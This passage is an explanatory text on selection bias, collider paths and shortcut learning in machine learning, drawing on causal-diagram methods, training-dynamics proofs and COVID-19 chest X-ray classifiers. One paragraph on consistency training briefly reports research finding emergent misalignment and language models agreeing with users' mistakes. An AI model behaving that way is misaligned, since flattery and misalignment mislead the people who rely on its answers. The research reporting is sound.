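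The last result holds even though dose is unrelated to tumour volume. The scan is a collider between volume and dose, so among scans with the same value, selecting on dose also selects on volume. Suppose there is no noise, and a scan value of 10 is equally likely to come from a tumour of 8 and a dose of 2 or from a tumour of 4 and a dose of 6. The best estimate of the volume is then 6. If three quarters of the low-dose patients are missing from the training data, the best estimate in the remaining data is 4.8, and the model will underestimate these tumours on average at a clinic with the original mix of doses.

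Giving the model the dose as an input would solve the problem, because selection would then depend only on an input and the same missing patients would produce covariate shift. The type of shift therefore depends on both who is missing and what the developer recorded.

A change in P(Y | X) can also come from a changed mechanism or a hidden common cause, and the remedies differ. Butler and colleagues imagine a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital because the two hospitals use monitors that give different readings for the same patient. Its developers reweight the training cases to resemble the new patients, which doesn't help, when they should have calibrated the monitors.

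### Choosing inputs that stay reliable

Subbaswamy and Saria use the diagram to choose a model's inputs before anyone has data from the new setting. Their method relies on paths, which are sequences of arrows connecting two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Information can flow along an open path. In a chain A → B → C or a fork A ← B → C, conditioning on B closes the path. Conditioning on a collider, as with hospital admission, opens the path instead. Giving a model a variable as an input amounts to conditioning on that variable.

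The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw the label, the available inputs and any important causes that nobody recorded. Add S if the data are a selection.
2. Mark the parts of the diagram that may change between settings, including S.
3. Starting with all the inputs, look for open paths that connect an input to the label through a marked part. These are the unstable paths.
4. Drop the inputs at the ends of these paths, starting with the shortest paths, and check again after each round, because dropping an input can open another path.
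5. Check whether any dropped input can return in an adjusted form.

Their example is a model that screens for meningitis using blood pressure and a record of whether the patient takes beta blockers. Meningitis and beta blockers both lower blood pressure. People who take beta blockers but don't have meningitis are rare in the hospital's data, because a local clinic looks after them. This creates the unstable path beta blockers → S ← meningitis, so the developer drops beta blockers as an input.

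But removing beta blocker use from the inputs makes blood pressure unreliable too. It opens the path blood pressure ← beta blockers → S ← meningitis, which connects blood pressure to the label. A low reading now partly indicates that the patient takes beta blockers, which is a sign of meningitis in this hospital's data. So the developer has to drop blood pressure as well, which leaves no inputs.

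The last step recovers some of the information. If the drug lowers blood pressure by 15 points and a patient who takes it has a reading of 95, the developer can give the model the value 110, an estimate of the reading without the drug. This value still responds to meningitis but no longer depends on whether the patient takes beta blockers. The calculation assumes that the drug's effect adds to the other influences on blood pressure, and a poor estimate of that effect can make the predictions worse.

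Subbaswamy and Saria tested the method on hospital records of 27,633 patients, of whom 388 had a form of sepsis that affects the blood. They set aside a third of the patients as an unselected test group. They then removed 90% of the remaining patients who had received a relevant treatment but did not have sepsis, which gave a selection odds ratio of 10 between treatment and sepsis. The ordinary model used treatments, chronic conditions, age and a measure of blood clotting. The stable model left out the treatments and used an adjusted clotting measure. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, which are higher when a model finds more cases of sepsis with fewer false alarms.

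| Model | Patients selected like the training data | Unselected patients |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Stable | 0.38 | 0.30 |

Some of the decline would have happened without any false association, since sepsis was rarer among the unselected patients (1.4% against 2%) and rarity lowers this score for any model. But the ordinary model's score fell more than twice as much as the stable model's. The problem was barely visible in the area under the ROC curve, a more familiar measure, which fell only from 0.98 to 0.95 for the ordinary model.

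A third model, which received both the raw and the adjusted clotting measures, scored the same as the ordinary model. This makes sense because the difference between the two measures shows how much treatment a patient has had. Adding a reliable input doesn't help much if the model can still use the unreliable one. However, the test favoured the method, since the researchers created the selection themselves and knew exactly which patients were missing.

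### Closing a path without dropping the input

Sometimes the remedy is to add an input. In *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019) discuss a well-known model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die, because the hospital tended to send them straight to intensive care. This was dangerous because the model was meant to help decide whom to admit. The unstable path runs from asthma through intensive care to survival. If the records had shown who went to intensive care, adding that as an input would have closed the path, and the model could have kept using asthma.

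In other cases no choice of inputs works. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* describes a model that diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Smoking, which nobody recorded, causes lung cancer and leads some doctors to prescribe aspirin. Hospitals differ in how often their doctors do this. Aspirin also relieves chest pain. Using either aspirin or chest pain as an input opens a path from the prescription policy to the label through smoking.

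The paper's solution, called graph surgery, is to predict as though somebody had assigned aspirin to each patient regardless of smoking. In the diagram this removes every arrow into aspirin, including the one from the hospital's policy. With T for cancer, C for chest pain and A for aspirin, and do(A) for assigning aspirin in this way, the prediction becomes

P(T | C, do(A)) ∝ P(T) × P(C | T, A).

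An ordinary model would use P(T | A) where the surgical model uses P(T). Suppose 10% of patients have cancer, but 30% of those on aspirin do, because doctors at the training hospital prescribe aspirin mainly to smokers. Among patients on aspirin, 40% of those with cancer and 10% of those without it have chest pain. For a patient with chest pain who takes aspirin, the ordinary model gives a 63% chance of cancer and the surgical model gives 31%. The ordinary model is right at the training hospital, but the surgical model is right at a hospital that prescribes aspirin without regard to smoking.

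The stable answer is therefore less accurate wherever the old association still holds. *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* finds that stable models protect against the worst case, while unstable ones can do better on average. A developer who expects only a small change may reasonably keep a proxy.

A cruder approach is to remove the influence of everything that differs between settings. Dockès and colleagues trained models to predict which UK Biobank participants smoked, using training and test groups of different ages. Subtracting the effect of age from the inputs made the predictions worse in every combination they tried, because age was informative about smoking and the subtraction removed that information.

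### Four relations between a proxy and a label

A developer usually can't remove the proxy from images or text, since the grass, for example, is part of the photograph. A common alternative is to penalize a network during training if its internal representation carries information about the proxy. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022) show in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that the right penalty depends on how the proxy came to be associated with the label. They distinguish four relations and ask which independence constraints the core features satisfy under each, since a reliable representation should satisfy the same ones.

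| Relation | Source of the association | Are core features independent of the proxy? | Are they independent among cases with the same label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | There is no association | Yes | Yes |
| Causal | The label affects the proxy | No | Yes |
| Confounded | The label and the proxy share a cause | Yes | No |
| Selected | The label and the proxy both affect S | No | Yes |

The answers depend on which paths are open. In these diagrams, the core features affect the label. In the causal case, the path is core features → label → proxy, and holding the label fixed closes it. In the selected case, the path is core features → label → S ← proxy. The dataset is conditioned on S, so this path is open until we hold the label fixed. In the confounded case, the path is core features → label ← shared cause → proxy. The label is a collider on this path, so holding it fixed opens the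 path.

The curated animal photographs are an example of the selected relation. The curator kept all the typical pictures and 10% of the others, so most of the remaining cows stood on grass. A network that represents an animal's shape will therefore also carry information about the grass. A penalty on all information about the grass would push the network to discard shape, which is the feature the designer wants. A penalty applied separately to cows and to other animals would not have this effect.

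In the film review example, the second penalty would be the harmful one. Suppose horror fans give lower ratings than fans of romantic comedies, and films in both genres are equally good. Quality is then independent of genre overall, but among films with four stars, the horror films tend to be better. A network that represented quality correctly would therefore violate a constraint applied within each rating.

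Neither constraint in the table fits all four relations, and Kaur and colleagues prove that no other independence constraint on the core features, proxy and label does either. So any method that relies on one fixed constraint will fail on at least one dataset. If the core features also differ between environments, as when each hospital sees different patients, the constraints have to hold within each environment.

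Their own method, causally adaptive constraint minimization, applies the penalty that matches the relation the developer specifies for each proxy. They tested it on images of handwritten digits in which colour was associated with the label, rotation was not, and both changed between training and testing. The table compares it with ordinary training and with invariant risk minimization, which looks for a representation for which the same classifier works best in every training environment.

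| Method | Only colour changes | Only rotation changes | Both change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.9% | 61.9% | 25.2% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 50.0% | 61.2% | 39.6% |
| Causally adaptive constraint minimization | 70.4% | 62.4% | 54.1% |

A random guess would be right half the time. Ordinary training did much worse because the association between colour and label reversed in the test images, so relying on colour usually gave the wrong answer. When both colour and rotation changed, none of the 15 comparison methods reached 50%, and the adaptive method only just passed it. The adaptive method also had help, because the researchers specified how colour and rotation each related to the label. They tuned all the methods on images that resembled the test set, which a developer preparing for an unknown setting wouldn't have.

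Another experiment compared penalties on photographs of toys in which the lighting was associated with the type of toy. The correct penalty, applied within each label and environment, gave 85.4% accuracy. A penalty that ignored label and environment gave 72.7%, still better than the 65.5% from ordinary training. But when the researchers gave incorrect penalties more weight, accuracy fell below 40%.

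These image experiments cover only the independent and causal relations. The evidence for selection is the proof and a small synthetic dataset. That dataset had causal, confounded and selected versions, and neither of two common constraints was best in all three. The proof assumes that the core features fully determine the label, or at least that anything else affecting the label is unrelated to the features that drive selection.

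Another option is to reweight the data so that a simpler constraint fits. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, study labels and proxies that are associated although neither affects the other. They give each example the weight P(y)P(v) / P(y, v), where y is its label and v its proxy value, and then penalize any remaining information about the proxy. In the set of 220 animal photographs, each typical picture would get a weight of 0.55 and each untypical one a weight of 5.5, which removes the association between cows and grass. They show that the penalty would bias the model without the weights. Like other forms of weighting, the method needs positivity.

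### When nobody recorded the selection

These predictions require someone to draw S and the arrows into it, but often nobody observed the selection. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection* (Chen, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows how to turn a diagram with hidden selection into an ordinary one that describes only the selected cases. In the new diagram, the two-headed arrow (↔), which traditionally stands for an unrecorded common cause, can stand for a common cause, selection, or both.

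Their recipe starts with every variable that affects S, directly or indirectly, plus any variable already joined to one of these by a two-headed arrow. It then adds a two-headed arrow between every pair in this set and deletes S.

Their example is a mechanic who sees only cars that failed to start. A car needs a charged battery and a working starter. Suppose one car in ten has a flat battery and, independently, one in ten has a broken starter. The cars in the garage have the same statistics as the patients in Berkson's hospital. A mechanic who ignored the selection would expect charging the battery to get a car going 90% of the time, since 90% of all cars have a working starter. Only 47% of the cars in the garage do. The diagram battery ↔ starter, with probabilities taken from the garage's records, gives the right answer, and the mechanic doesn't have to know why the two faults are associated.

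This works because the mechanic changes the battery after selection. If somebody had charged it the day before, the car might never have come to the garage. Chen and colleagues therefore mark every variable that affected selection and advise against using the new diagram to predict the effects of changing any of them.

The simplification also loses information that a designer of robust models may need. If we apply the recipe to the selected relation in Kaur and colleagues' scheme, it joins the core features, the label and the proxy to one another with two-headed arrows. The core features and the proxy are still independent among cases with the same label, but the diagram no longer shows this constraint, which is the one the designer was looking for. Chen and colleagues' approach suits questions about the selected cases, but we still need to know how those cases were selected to predict what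 happens when the selection changes.

### How much depends on the diagram

Butler and colleagues turn these ideas into a procedure for healthcare. Developers first decide what to predict and where they will use the model. They then draw the causal diagram, mark what may change, and check whether enough reliable inputs remain. Finally, they choose a strategy, such as dropping a feature or adapting the model to each site.

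Butler and colleagues describe a model that predicts severe dementia within two years from a blood marker and from whether the patient takes the drug donepezil. If the model is trained at a clinic that prescribes the drug only for advanced symptoms, it would give false alarms at a clinic that prescribes it at the first signs. They recommend using the marker alone unless data from the new clinic are available beforehand. This case and the others in the paper are hypothetical, so they illustrate the reasoning but don't test it. Butler and colleagues also warn that causal diagrams of real systems are often wrong or incomplete. If developers leave out an arrow, they will not check the paths that include it.

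Developers can use data to correct some of these mistakes, but not all. They can check whether a proxy is associated with the label, which separates the independent relation from the other three. Kaur and colleagues give further tests that use data from several environments, but these require that the developer has recorded every proxy, that all the proxies associated with the label have the same kind of relation to it, and that the core features don't vary between environments. They conclude that developers cannot, in general, use observed data to tell the causal, confounded and selected relations apart, so someone has to specify which relation holds.

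After the online shop's moderators deleted some reviews, 90 positive and 30 negative reviews that mentioned delivery remained, along with 90 of each that didn't. A hypothetical second shop has the same totals without deleting anything. Sixty of its reviewers belong to a club with free express delivery, and all of them left positive reviews that mention delivery. Of the other 240 reviews, 60 mention delivery and 180 don't, and each group is half positive and half negative.

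A model trained on these two properties would learn the same rule from either shop. If both shops used it on every incoming review, "delivery" would stop predicting a happy customer at the first shop, because the model would see the complaints that the moderators used to delete. At the second shop, "delivery" would keep predicting a happy customer as long as the club kept its share of the customers. The moderators could tell us which shop the counts came from, but we couldn't work it out from the counts alone.

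## Does a model learn a false association just because the data contain it?

Two networks trained on the same filtered reviews can learn different rules, even though the selection odds ratio is the same for both. Whether a network uses a proxy also depends on how easily it can extract the proxy from the input compared with the core feature.

### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label in training, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it. Filtering changes predictivity. If half the examples have the feature and half have a positive label, we can convert the odds ratio into q, the share of examples in which the two agree:

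OR = (q / (1 − q))².

The curator kept 10% of the untypical animal photographs, which left 220 photographs in total. Grass matches the label in 91% of them and shape matches it in all of them, so shape has the higher predictivity. But grass may fill most of a picture, and a network can detect it from colour alone.

Hermann and colleagues built artificial data in which they could set how predictive and how available each feature was. Each example contained a core feature, which gave the right label 90% of the time, and a shortcut feature. They made the shortcut more available by amplifying its signal in the input. They then compared each trained network with the best possible classifier for the same data, and counted it as bias only when the network relied on the shortcut more than that classifier did.

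When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the amplified one. When the shortcut's signal was 64 times as strong as the core feature's, they relied too much on the shortcut, which was right only 85% of the time. This bias was larger in deeper networks and small in linear models. In another test, the two features were the colours of a circle and a square. The image classifier ResNet-18 relied too heavily on the larger shape's colour, even when it was the less reliable guide. This may help explain why classifiers use backgrounds instead of the smaller objects in front of them.

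The difficulty of the core task matters too. In *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023), models did not rely on the proxy when the core task was easy, even when the features were strongly dependent on each other, but they relied on it more as the task became harder. Models with more capacity were less affected at a given difficulty, whereas Hermann and colleagues found that depth made the bias worse. So it is hard to say in general whether a larger network is less likely to rely on a proxy.

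### How an easy proxy holds back the core feature

Most networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, a measure of error. With the usual loss for classification, each example influences the next adjustment in proportion to one minus the probability the model gives the correct label. An example the model already gets right with confidence therefore has almost no influence.

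We can follow this in the 220 animal photographs, of which 200 are typical and 20 are untypical:

1. At first the network gives every label a probability of 50%, so each picture has an influence of 0.5. All 220 pictures push the network towards using shape, with a total of 110. The typical pictures push it towards using grass and the untypical ones push it away, which leaves 90.
2. Suppose the grass signal is ten times as strong in the input. The weight on grass then changes ten times as fast for the same push, and each change has ten times the effect on the output. The part of the output that depends on grass grows about 80 times as fast as the part that depends on shape.
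3. The network soon predicts from grass alone, with 91% confidence. Each typical picture now has an influence of 0.09 and each untypical one 0.91. The two groups' pushes on the grass weight cancel out, so it stops changing.
4. The push towards shape has fallen from 110 to 36, and half of it comes from the 20 untypical pictures. The network may slowly learn shape from them, or it may memorize them.

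If the curator had kept only two of the untypical pictures (1%), the push towards shape would have fallen from 101 to 4. If the curator had kept none, the push would keep falling towards zero. A stricter filter therefore makes the proxy more predictive and removes most of the pressure to learn anything else.

### When the core feature alone would be enough

Sometimes a proxy does improve predictions on the training distribution. At the specialist hospital, the absence of asthma was good evidence of heart failure, and any competent learner would have used it. The definition in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) requires the spurious feature to carry information about the label during training that the core feature lacks, and to carry none in deployment.

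The animal photographs don't fit this definition because the grass adds no information beyond the animal's shape, so a perfect learner would ignore the grass. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked why ordinary training produces shortcut learning even in cases like this.

They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 input values each. One value was the label itself, written as 1 or −1, so it was a perfect core feature. Another was the shortcut, which agreed with the label 90% of the time and was ten times as large. The other 298 values were noise. They then tested the model on data in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

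The model classified every training example correctly, and its training loss fell to around a billionth. It classified less than 40% of the test examples correctly, even after 50,000 passes through the training set. It was right on about 90% of the test examples in which the shortcut agreed with the label, and on about 30% of the others. It had used the shortcut for the roughly 900 training examples where the shortcut gave the right label, and memorized the noise in the remaining 100.

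This happens because, of all the linear models that classify the training data perfectly, gradient descent approaches the one that needs the smallest weights to put every example a fixed distance, called the margin, on the correct side of the boundary. A core value of 1 needs a weight of 1 to produce a margin of 1, but a shortcut value of 10 needs a weight of only 0.1. Puli and colleagues proved that using the shortcut and memorizing the exceptions takes smaller weights overall than relying mainly on the core feature if the exceptions are few, the shortcut is strong and there are enough noise values. A model can favor the shortcut even when it has fewer weights than training examples, as the model here did.

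They proposed changing the loss to penalize margins that are too large as well as those that are too small. In their linear setting, a model with exactly the same margin on every training example must use only the core feature. The modified losses also reduced shortcut learning on several image and language tasks.

### What the kernel analysis adds

In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) argue that the preference for large margins is only part of the cause. They use the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which describes how much a training step on one example changes a network's output on another. The kernel can be split into patterns called eigenfunctions, each with an eigenvalue. In very wide networks trained on squared error, the error along each pattern shrinks exponentially at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue, so the network learns patterns with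 larger eigenvalues faster.

Lim and colleagues analysed linear networks trained on data that form clusters, such as cows on grass and cows elsewhere. When the cluster centres are about equally far from the origin, patterns that correspond to larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them first. They also keep more influence at the end of training. If the clusters lie in separate directions, the final weight on a cluster's direction has the size

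w = πm / (v + πm²),

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its centre from the origin and v is the average variance within clusters.

Suppose each of the four groups of animal photographs forms its own cluster, with m = 1. The typical groups each make up 45% of the data and the untypical ones 5% each. The weight for a typical group is about seven times the weight for an untypical one if v = 1, but only 1.2 times if v = 0.01. Unequal group sizes therefore affect the finished model much more when the pictures within each group vary a lot.

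With squared error as the loss, adding a penalty on large outputs did not change the relative weights. With the usual classification loss, a strong penalty moved the model towards the squared-error solution, which still favours the larger clusters. This is consistent with the proof by Puli and colleagues, because their core feature had exactly the same strength in every example. Lim and colleagues' clusters are noisy, so a simple rule based on the core feature cannot give every example the same margin.

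They also tested a pretrained ResNet-18 on two standard image sets. In one, Waterbirds, 95% of waterbirds in the training set appear in front of water and 95% of landbirds in front of land. In both sets, the shortcut label matched the network's fastest-learned patterns better than the true label did. But the researchers had identified the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, so it is less surprising that the network had learned them. They warn that their measure can miss a shortcut when a stronger one is present.

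### A proof for a core feature in two parts

Linear models cannot show what happens when the core feature is a combination of inputs. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a small neural network with one hidden layer. The network is trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a random batch of examples.

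Every input value in their data is 1 or −1. The label is positive when the first two values differ and negative when they match, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). Neither value predicts the label by itself. The third value is the proxy, which agrees with the label in all but a small share λ of examples. The remaining values are noise.

Training goes through three stages:

1. In a very short first stage, each neuron's weight on the proxy takes the same sign as the neuron's effect on the output, so that the neuron pushes the prediction in the direction the proxy indicates.
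2. The proxy weights then grow exponentially. The core weights grow in the same way but from a much smaller start, because a neuron has to combine two inputs before they help. By the end of this stage, the network predicts almost entirely from the proxy.
3. The network is now confident on the examples where the proxy works, so they have little influence. Growth in the proxy weights slows, but growth in the core weights almost stops.

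LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that, as the number of input values increases, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the proxy agrees with the label and 0% on the exceptions. This remains true after the network has trained on about as much data as it would need to learn XOR without the proxy.

The proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. If the share stays constant, the network may recover. In simulations with 100 input values, it learned the XOR rule when exceptions were common enough, with several neurons picking it up around step 500. In a simplified model of one neuron, the core feature eventually overtakes the proxy, after growing at a rate of

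2λ(1 − λ) × log((1 − λ) / λ).

The first part, 2λ(1 − λ), is the reduced push towards shape in the animal example, averaged over the pictures. The rate is 0.40 if 10% of the examples are exceptions, 0.09 if 1% are, and 0.014 if 0.1% are. When exceptions are rare, learning can therefore take so long that training ends first.

The proxy remained in a separate group of neurons even after the network learned the core feature. *Complexity Matters* (2024) had earlier reported the same separation, and also found that networks learn core features more slowly when the proxy is stronger or simpler. A network may therefore perform well on exceptions and still contain a proxy that later training could strengthen.

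Batch size may also matter. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained networks on coloured digits and found that they learned colour quickly, while shape became dominant only later. Smaller batches reduced the reliance on colour, and random noise in the images increased it. They conclude from their theory that small-batch training favours core features, but the theory assumes that the network already has separate parts for each feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof uses large batches and very rare exceptions, so the two results cover different conditions.

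### How reliable the proxy is early in training

If learning one feature first hinders a network from learning others, making the proxy unreliable early in training might help. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, tested this on photographs of ten kinds of object. They laid a texture over each photograph and varied how often it matched the object, from 10% (chance) to 100% of the time. They then tested the models on images whose texture belonged to a different kind of object.

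One set of tests involved training only a simple classifier on fixed features, mostly taken from pretrained networks. The other involved training whole networks.

| Texture matches object in training | Fixed features: chose object | Fixed features: chose texture | Whole network: chose object | Whole network: chose texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 5% | 31% | 7% |
| 25% | 55% | 10% | 24% | 29% |
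| 50% | 51% | 18% | 15% | 56% |
| 75% | 45% | 29% | 9% | 75% |
| 100% | 11% | 86% | 0% | 100% |

Both the classifiers on fixed features and the whole networks relied more on texture when it was more reliable. When the texture matched 75% of the time, the classifiers followed it in 29% of conflicting images and the whole networks in 75%. The classifiers probably followed it less because the pretrained features already made the objects easy to recognize. Degrading the images did not help if the texture still matched every time. The classifiers on fixed features then recognized the object in only 6% of conflicting images.

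The benefit of starting with an unreliable texture did not last. The researchers trained the whole networks further on images in which the texture was highly predictive. After one pass through these images, even the networks that had started with a 10% match rate followed the texture in 83% of conflicting images. After 48 passes, all the networks followed it every time. A developer who balances the data for early training but then fine-tunes on a heavily filtered set may lose the benefit almost immediately.

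### Images that imitate selection

*Latent Adversarial Debiasing* (Darlow, Jastrzębski and Storkey, 2020) connected these learning effects to colliders. In its example, people photograph dogs on walks and cats on sofas, although both animals go indoors and outdoors. The collider is whether someone takes a picture.

In one experiment, they added a single pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, and the pixel's position indicated the digit. At first, the loss was more sensitive to the rest of the image than to the positions where this pixel could appear. After 230 training steps, the reverse was true, and the trained network did no better than chance on test images.

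They then used three sets of images in which a proxy always matched the label: digits on coloured backgrounds, coloured digits, and small photographs with a different kind of damage for each class, such as fog or pixelation. They added the colours and damage themselves instead of filtering a larger collection, so the images resemble the result of selection.

To remedy this, the researchers first compress each image into a short code. They train a simple classifier to predict the label from the code, assuming that it will use the easiest feature. They then alter the code until this classifier is as uncertain as possible, turn the code back into an image, and train a larger network on the altered images with the original labels.

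| Images | Ordinary training, proxy varies in test | Ordinary training, proxy constant in test | Their method, proxy varies in test | Their method, proxy constant in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits on coloured backgrounds | 0% | 11% | 99% | 95% |
| Coloured digits | 0% | 10% | 99% | 98% |
| Damaged photographs | 12% | 21% | 40% | 52% |

Guessing would be right 10% of the time, so the model had learned almost nothing useful about the digits from ordinary training. The method did much better, but it relied on the assumption that the easier feature was the wrong one. The proxy and the core feature always agreed in the data, so the data could not be used to determine which to remove. If the core feature had been easier to learn, the same procedure would have removed it instead.

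### Filtering restaurant reviews

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) created a shortcut by filtering restaurant reviews. They kept only positive reviews that mentioned ambiance and negative reviews that did not. This is the animal curator's strict rule applied to text. The keep rates are 1 for two groups and 0 for the other two, so the selection odds ratio is infinite.

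The researchers used open-weight language models, which had to rate each review's sentiment from 0 to 4. The kept set had 4,038 reviews, and the researchers used 2,019 of them for the first round of fine-tuning. They tested the models on 4,279 counter-examples, such as complaints that mentioned ambiance.

After fine-tuning, the models followed the ambiance pattern in 40.3% of the counter-examples on average. If they had learned only that pattern, the figure would have been close to 100%. Language models can already recognize praise and complaints before fine-tuning, so the core feature was probably easy to use, although the experiment didn't test this. The 40.3% is probably higher than the filter's usual effect, because the researchers excluded runs where fine-tuning didn't produce the pattern. It may also include reviews that the models misjudged for other reasons.

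The design follows an earlier task in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (2023) applied a milder filter to the same collection of reviews, so that mentions of food had a correlation of 0.72 with the outcome. This filter also lowered accuracy under ordinary training, from 85% on the original data to 64% on the filtered version.

Africa and Mani then tested whether consistency training would weaken the ambiance pattern. This training encourages a model to give similar answers across related prompts or repeated attempts, often by fine-tuning it on its own answers. Across seven methods, reliance on ambiance fell in 86 of 173 runs, about half. One method, which makes a model's internal activations similar for related prompts, raised reliance by 9.5 percentage points on average. Another, which makes its outputs similar, lowered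 it by 13.2 points, but neither change was statistically significant.

Models with 70 billion parameters did better. Their reliance fell in nine of ten runs and by 25.5 points on average, but the researchers used only one random seed at this size. The same kinds of training had clearer effects on other problems. For example, they usually reduced emergent misalignment and increased the tendency to agree with users' mistakes. There is no general reason to expect consistency to remove a proxy, since a model that always associates ambiance with praise is already consistent.

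### What to add to the selection odds ratio

A developer who wants to predict behaviour needs to know how strong the proxy is relative to the core feature for the network in question. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a simple condition for the start of training. If the proxy agrees with the label in a share α of examples, the network learns it faster than the core feature when

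βˢ(2α − 1) > βᶜ,

where βˢ is the strength of the proxy and βᶜ the strength of the core feature. We can combine this with the conversion from odds ratios and the calculation for the animal photographs. The table assumes that half the examples have the proxy, half have a positive label, and the core feature is always right.

| Odds ratio in the kept data | Proxy agrees with label | Strength the proxy needs to be learned first | Push towards the core feature that remains once the network uses the proxy |
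|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Not possible | 100% |
| 3 | 63% | 3.7 times the core feature's | 93% |
| 10 | 76% | 1.9 times | 73% |
| 100 | 91% | 1.2 times | 33% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 1.07 times | 12% |

At an odds ratio of 3, like the one the shop's moderators created, a network would learn the proxy first only if it was much easier to learn than the core feature, and the network would then still be under strong pressure to correct itself. As the odds ratio rises from 100 to 1,000, how much easier the proxy must be hardly changes, but the remaining pressure to correct falls by almost two thirds. The number of exceptions matters as well as their share, because a network can memorize 20 pictures more easily than 20,000.

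The condition comes from an approximation of early training and does not predict the finished model's behaviour. To predict that, a developer would also need to know what the network learned before it saw the filtered data and what further training it will receive. No one can measure the two strengths from the data alone, either. Park and colleagues trained two small networks, one convolutional and one based on attention, on digits whose textures always matched the label. When the texture and digit conflicted, the convolutional network recognized the digit in 3% of images and the attention-based network in 48%.

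## What do medical imaging failures show about how cases enter a dataset?

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported neural networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays almost perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such networks and found that most of their accuracy came from how developers had assembled the images. X-rays of infected patients were scarce, so developers had taken them from one place and X-rays of uninfected people from another.

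### Positives from one source, negatives from another

DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on two datasets. They modelled Dataset I on the published work. Its positive images came from GitHub-COVID, a collection taken from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and nearly all its negatives came from ChestX-ray14, the archive of a single American hospital. They expected Dataset II to cause fewer problems because both of its sources came from the Valencia region of Spain.

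| Dataset | Source | X-rays with COVID-19 | X-rays without COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | GitHub-COVID | about 312 | about 96 |
| I | ChestX-ray14 | 0 | 112,120 |
| II | BIMCV-COVID-19+ | 1,596 | 0 |
| II | PadChest | 0 | 96,270 |

Dataset II contains only two of the four combinations of source and label. Dataset I contains three, because about a quarter of the GitHub-COVID images were negative. A single empty combination violates positivity, and if we treat empty combinations as having a keep rate of zero, the selection odds ratio is unbounded in both datasets.

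DeGrave and colleagues measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model scores a random positive image above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. Networks trained on either dataset had AUCs above 0.99 on new images from the same dataset, but 0.70 and 0.76 on images from the other one, so they lost about half of their advantage over guessing.

Simpler networks did no better. The researchers also considered whether the two datasets defined the disease differently, since X-rays in scientific papers probably show clearer signs of it. They relabelled the Spanish images, counting an image as positive only if a radiologist had seen evidence of COVID-19 in it, but the gap remained.

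Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, found the same problem even after cropping the images to the area around the lungs. Trained on German positives and American negatives, their network had an AUC of 1.00 on images from those sources and 0.38 on images from others. A score below 0.5 means the network usually ranked infected patients below uninfected ones. When they used two sources from the Valencia region, the AUCs were 0.96 and 0.63. They also noted that many earlier studies had taken their negatives from children aged one to five, while the COVID-19 patients were over 40 on average. A network could have separated those groups by the size of the rib cage.

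### Finding the cues

To find out what their networks were using, DeGrave and colleagues first made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the image edges, the diaphragm and the laterality markers, which are letters that label the left or right side of the body. The style of these markers differed between sources.

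They then trained generative networks to make negative X-rays look like positive ones and vice versa. These networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, a real sign of the disease, but also added or removed markers and altered the image borders. The classifiers usually assigned the altered images to the new class, so the changes must have included most of the features the classifiers relied on.

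The most direct evidence came from editing one cue at a time. When the researchers swapped the laterality markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the predicted chance of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to 50% in the negative one and fell from 99.995% to 98.8% in the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and almost none had as large an effect. In another negative X-ray, moving the shoulders to the top corners raised the prediction from about 1 in 76,000 to 1 in 120. These are single examples, but the edits left the patients' lungs unchanged, so they are the kind of evidence needed to show a spurious causal belief.

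Testing at another hospital would not have revealed every shortcut. Networks trained to recognize a patient's sex, or the direction from which the X-ray was taken, performed well in both datasets, with AUCs of at least 0.949. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both places, a classifier could use sex as a proxy without losing accuracy at the second hospital. DeGrave and colleagues therefore concluded that real signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that clinical use of such models was probably rare or nonexistent.

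### Confounding or selection?

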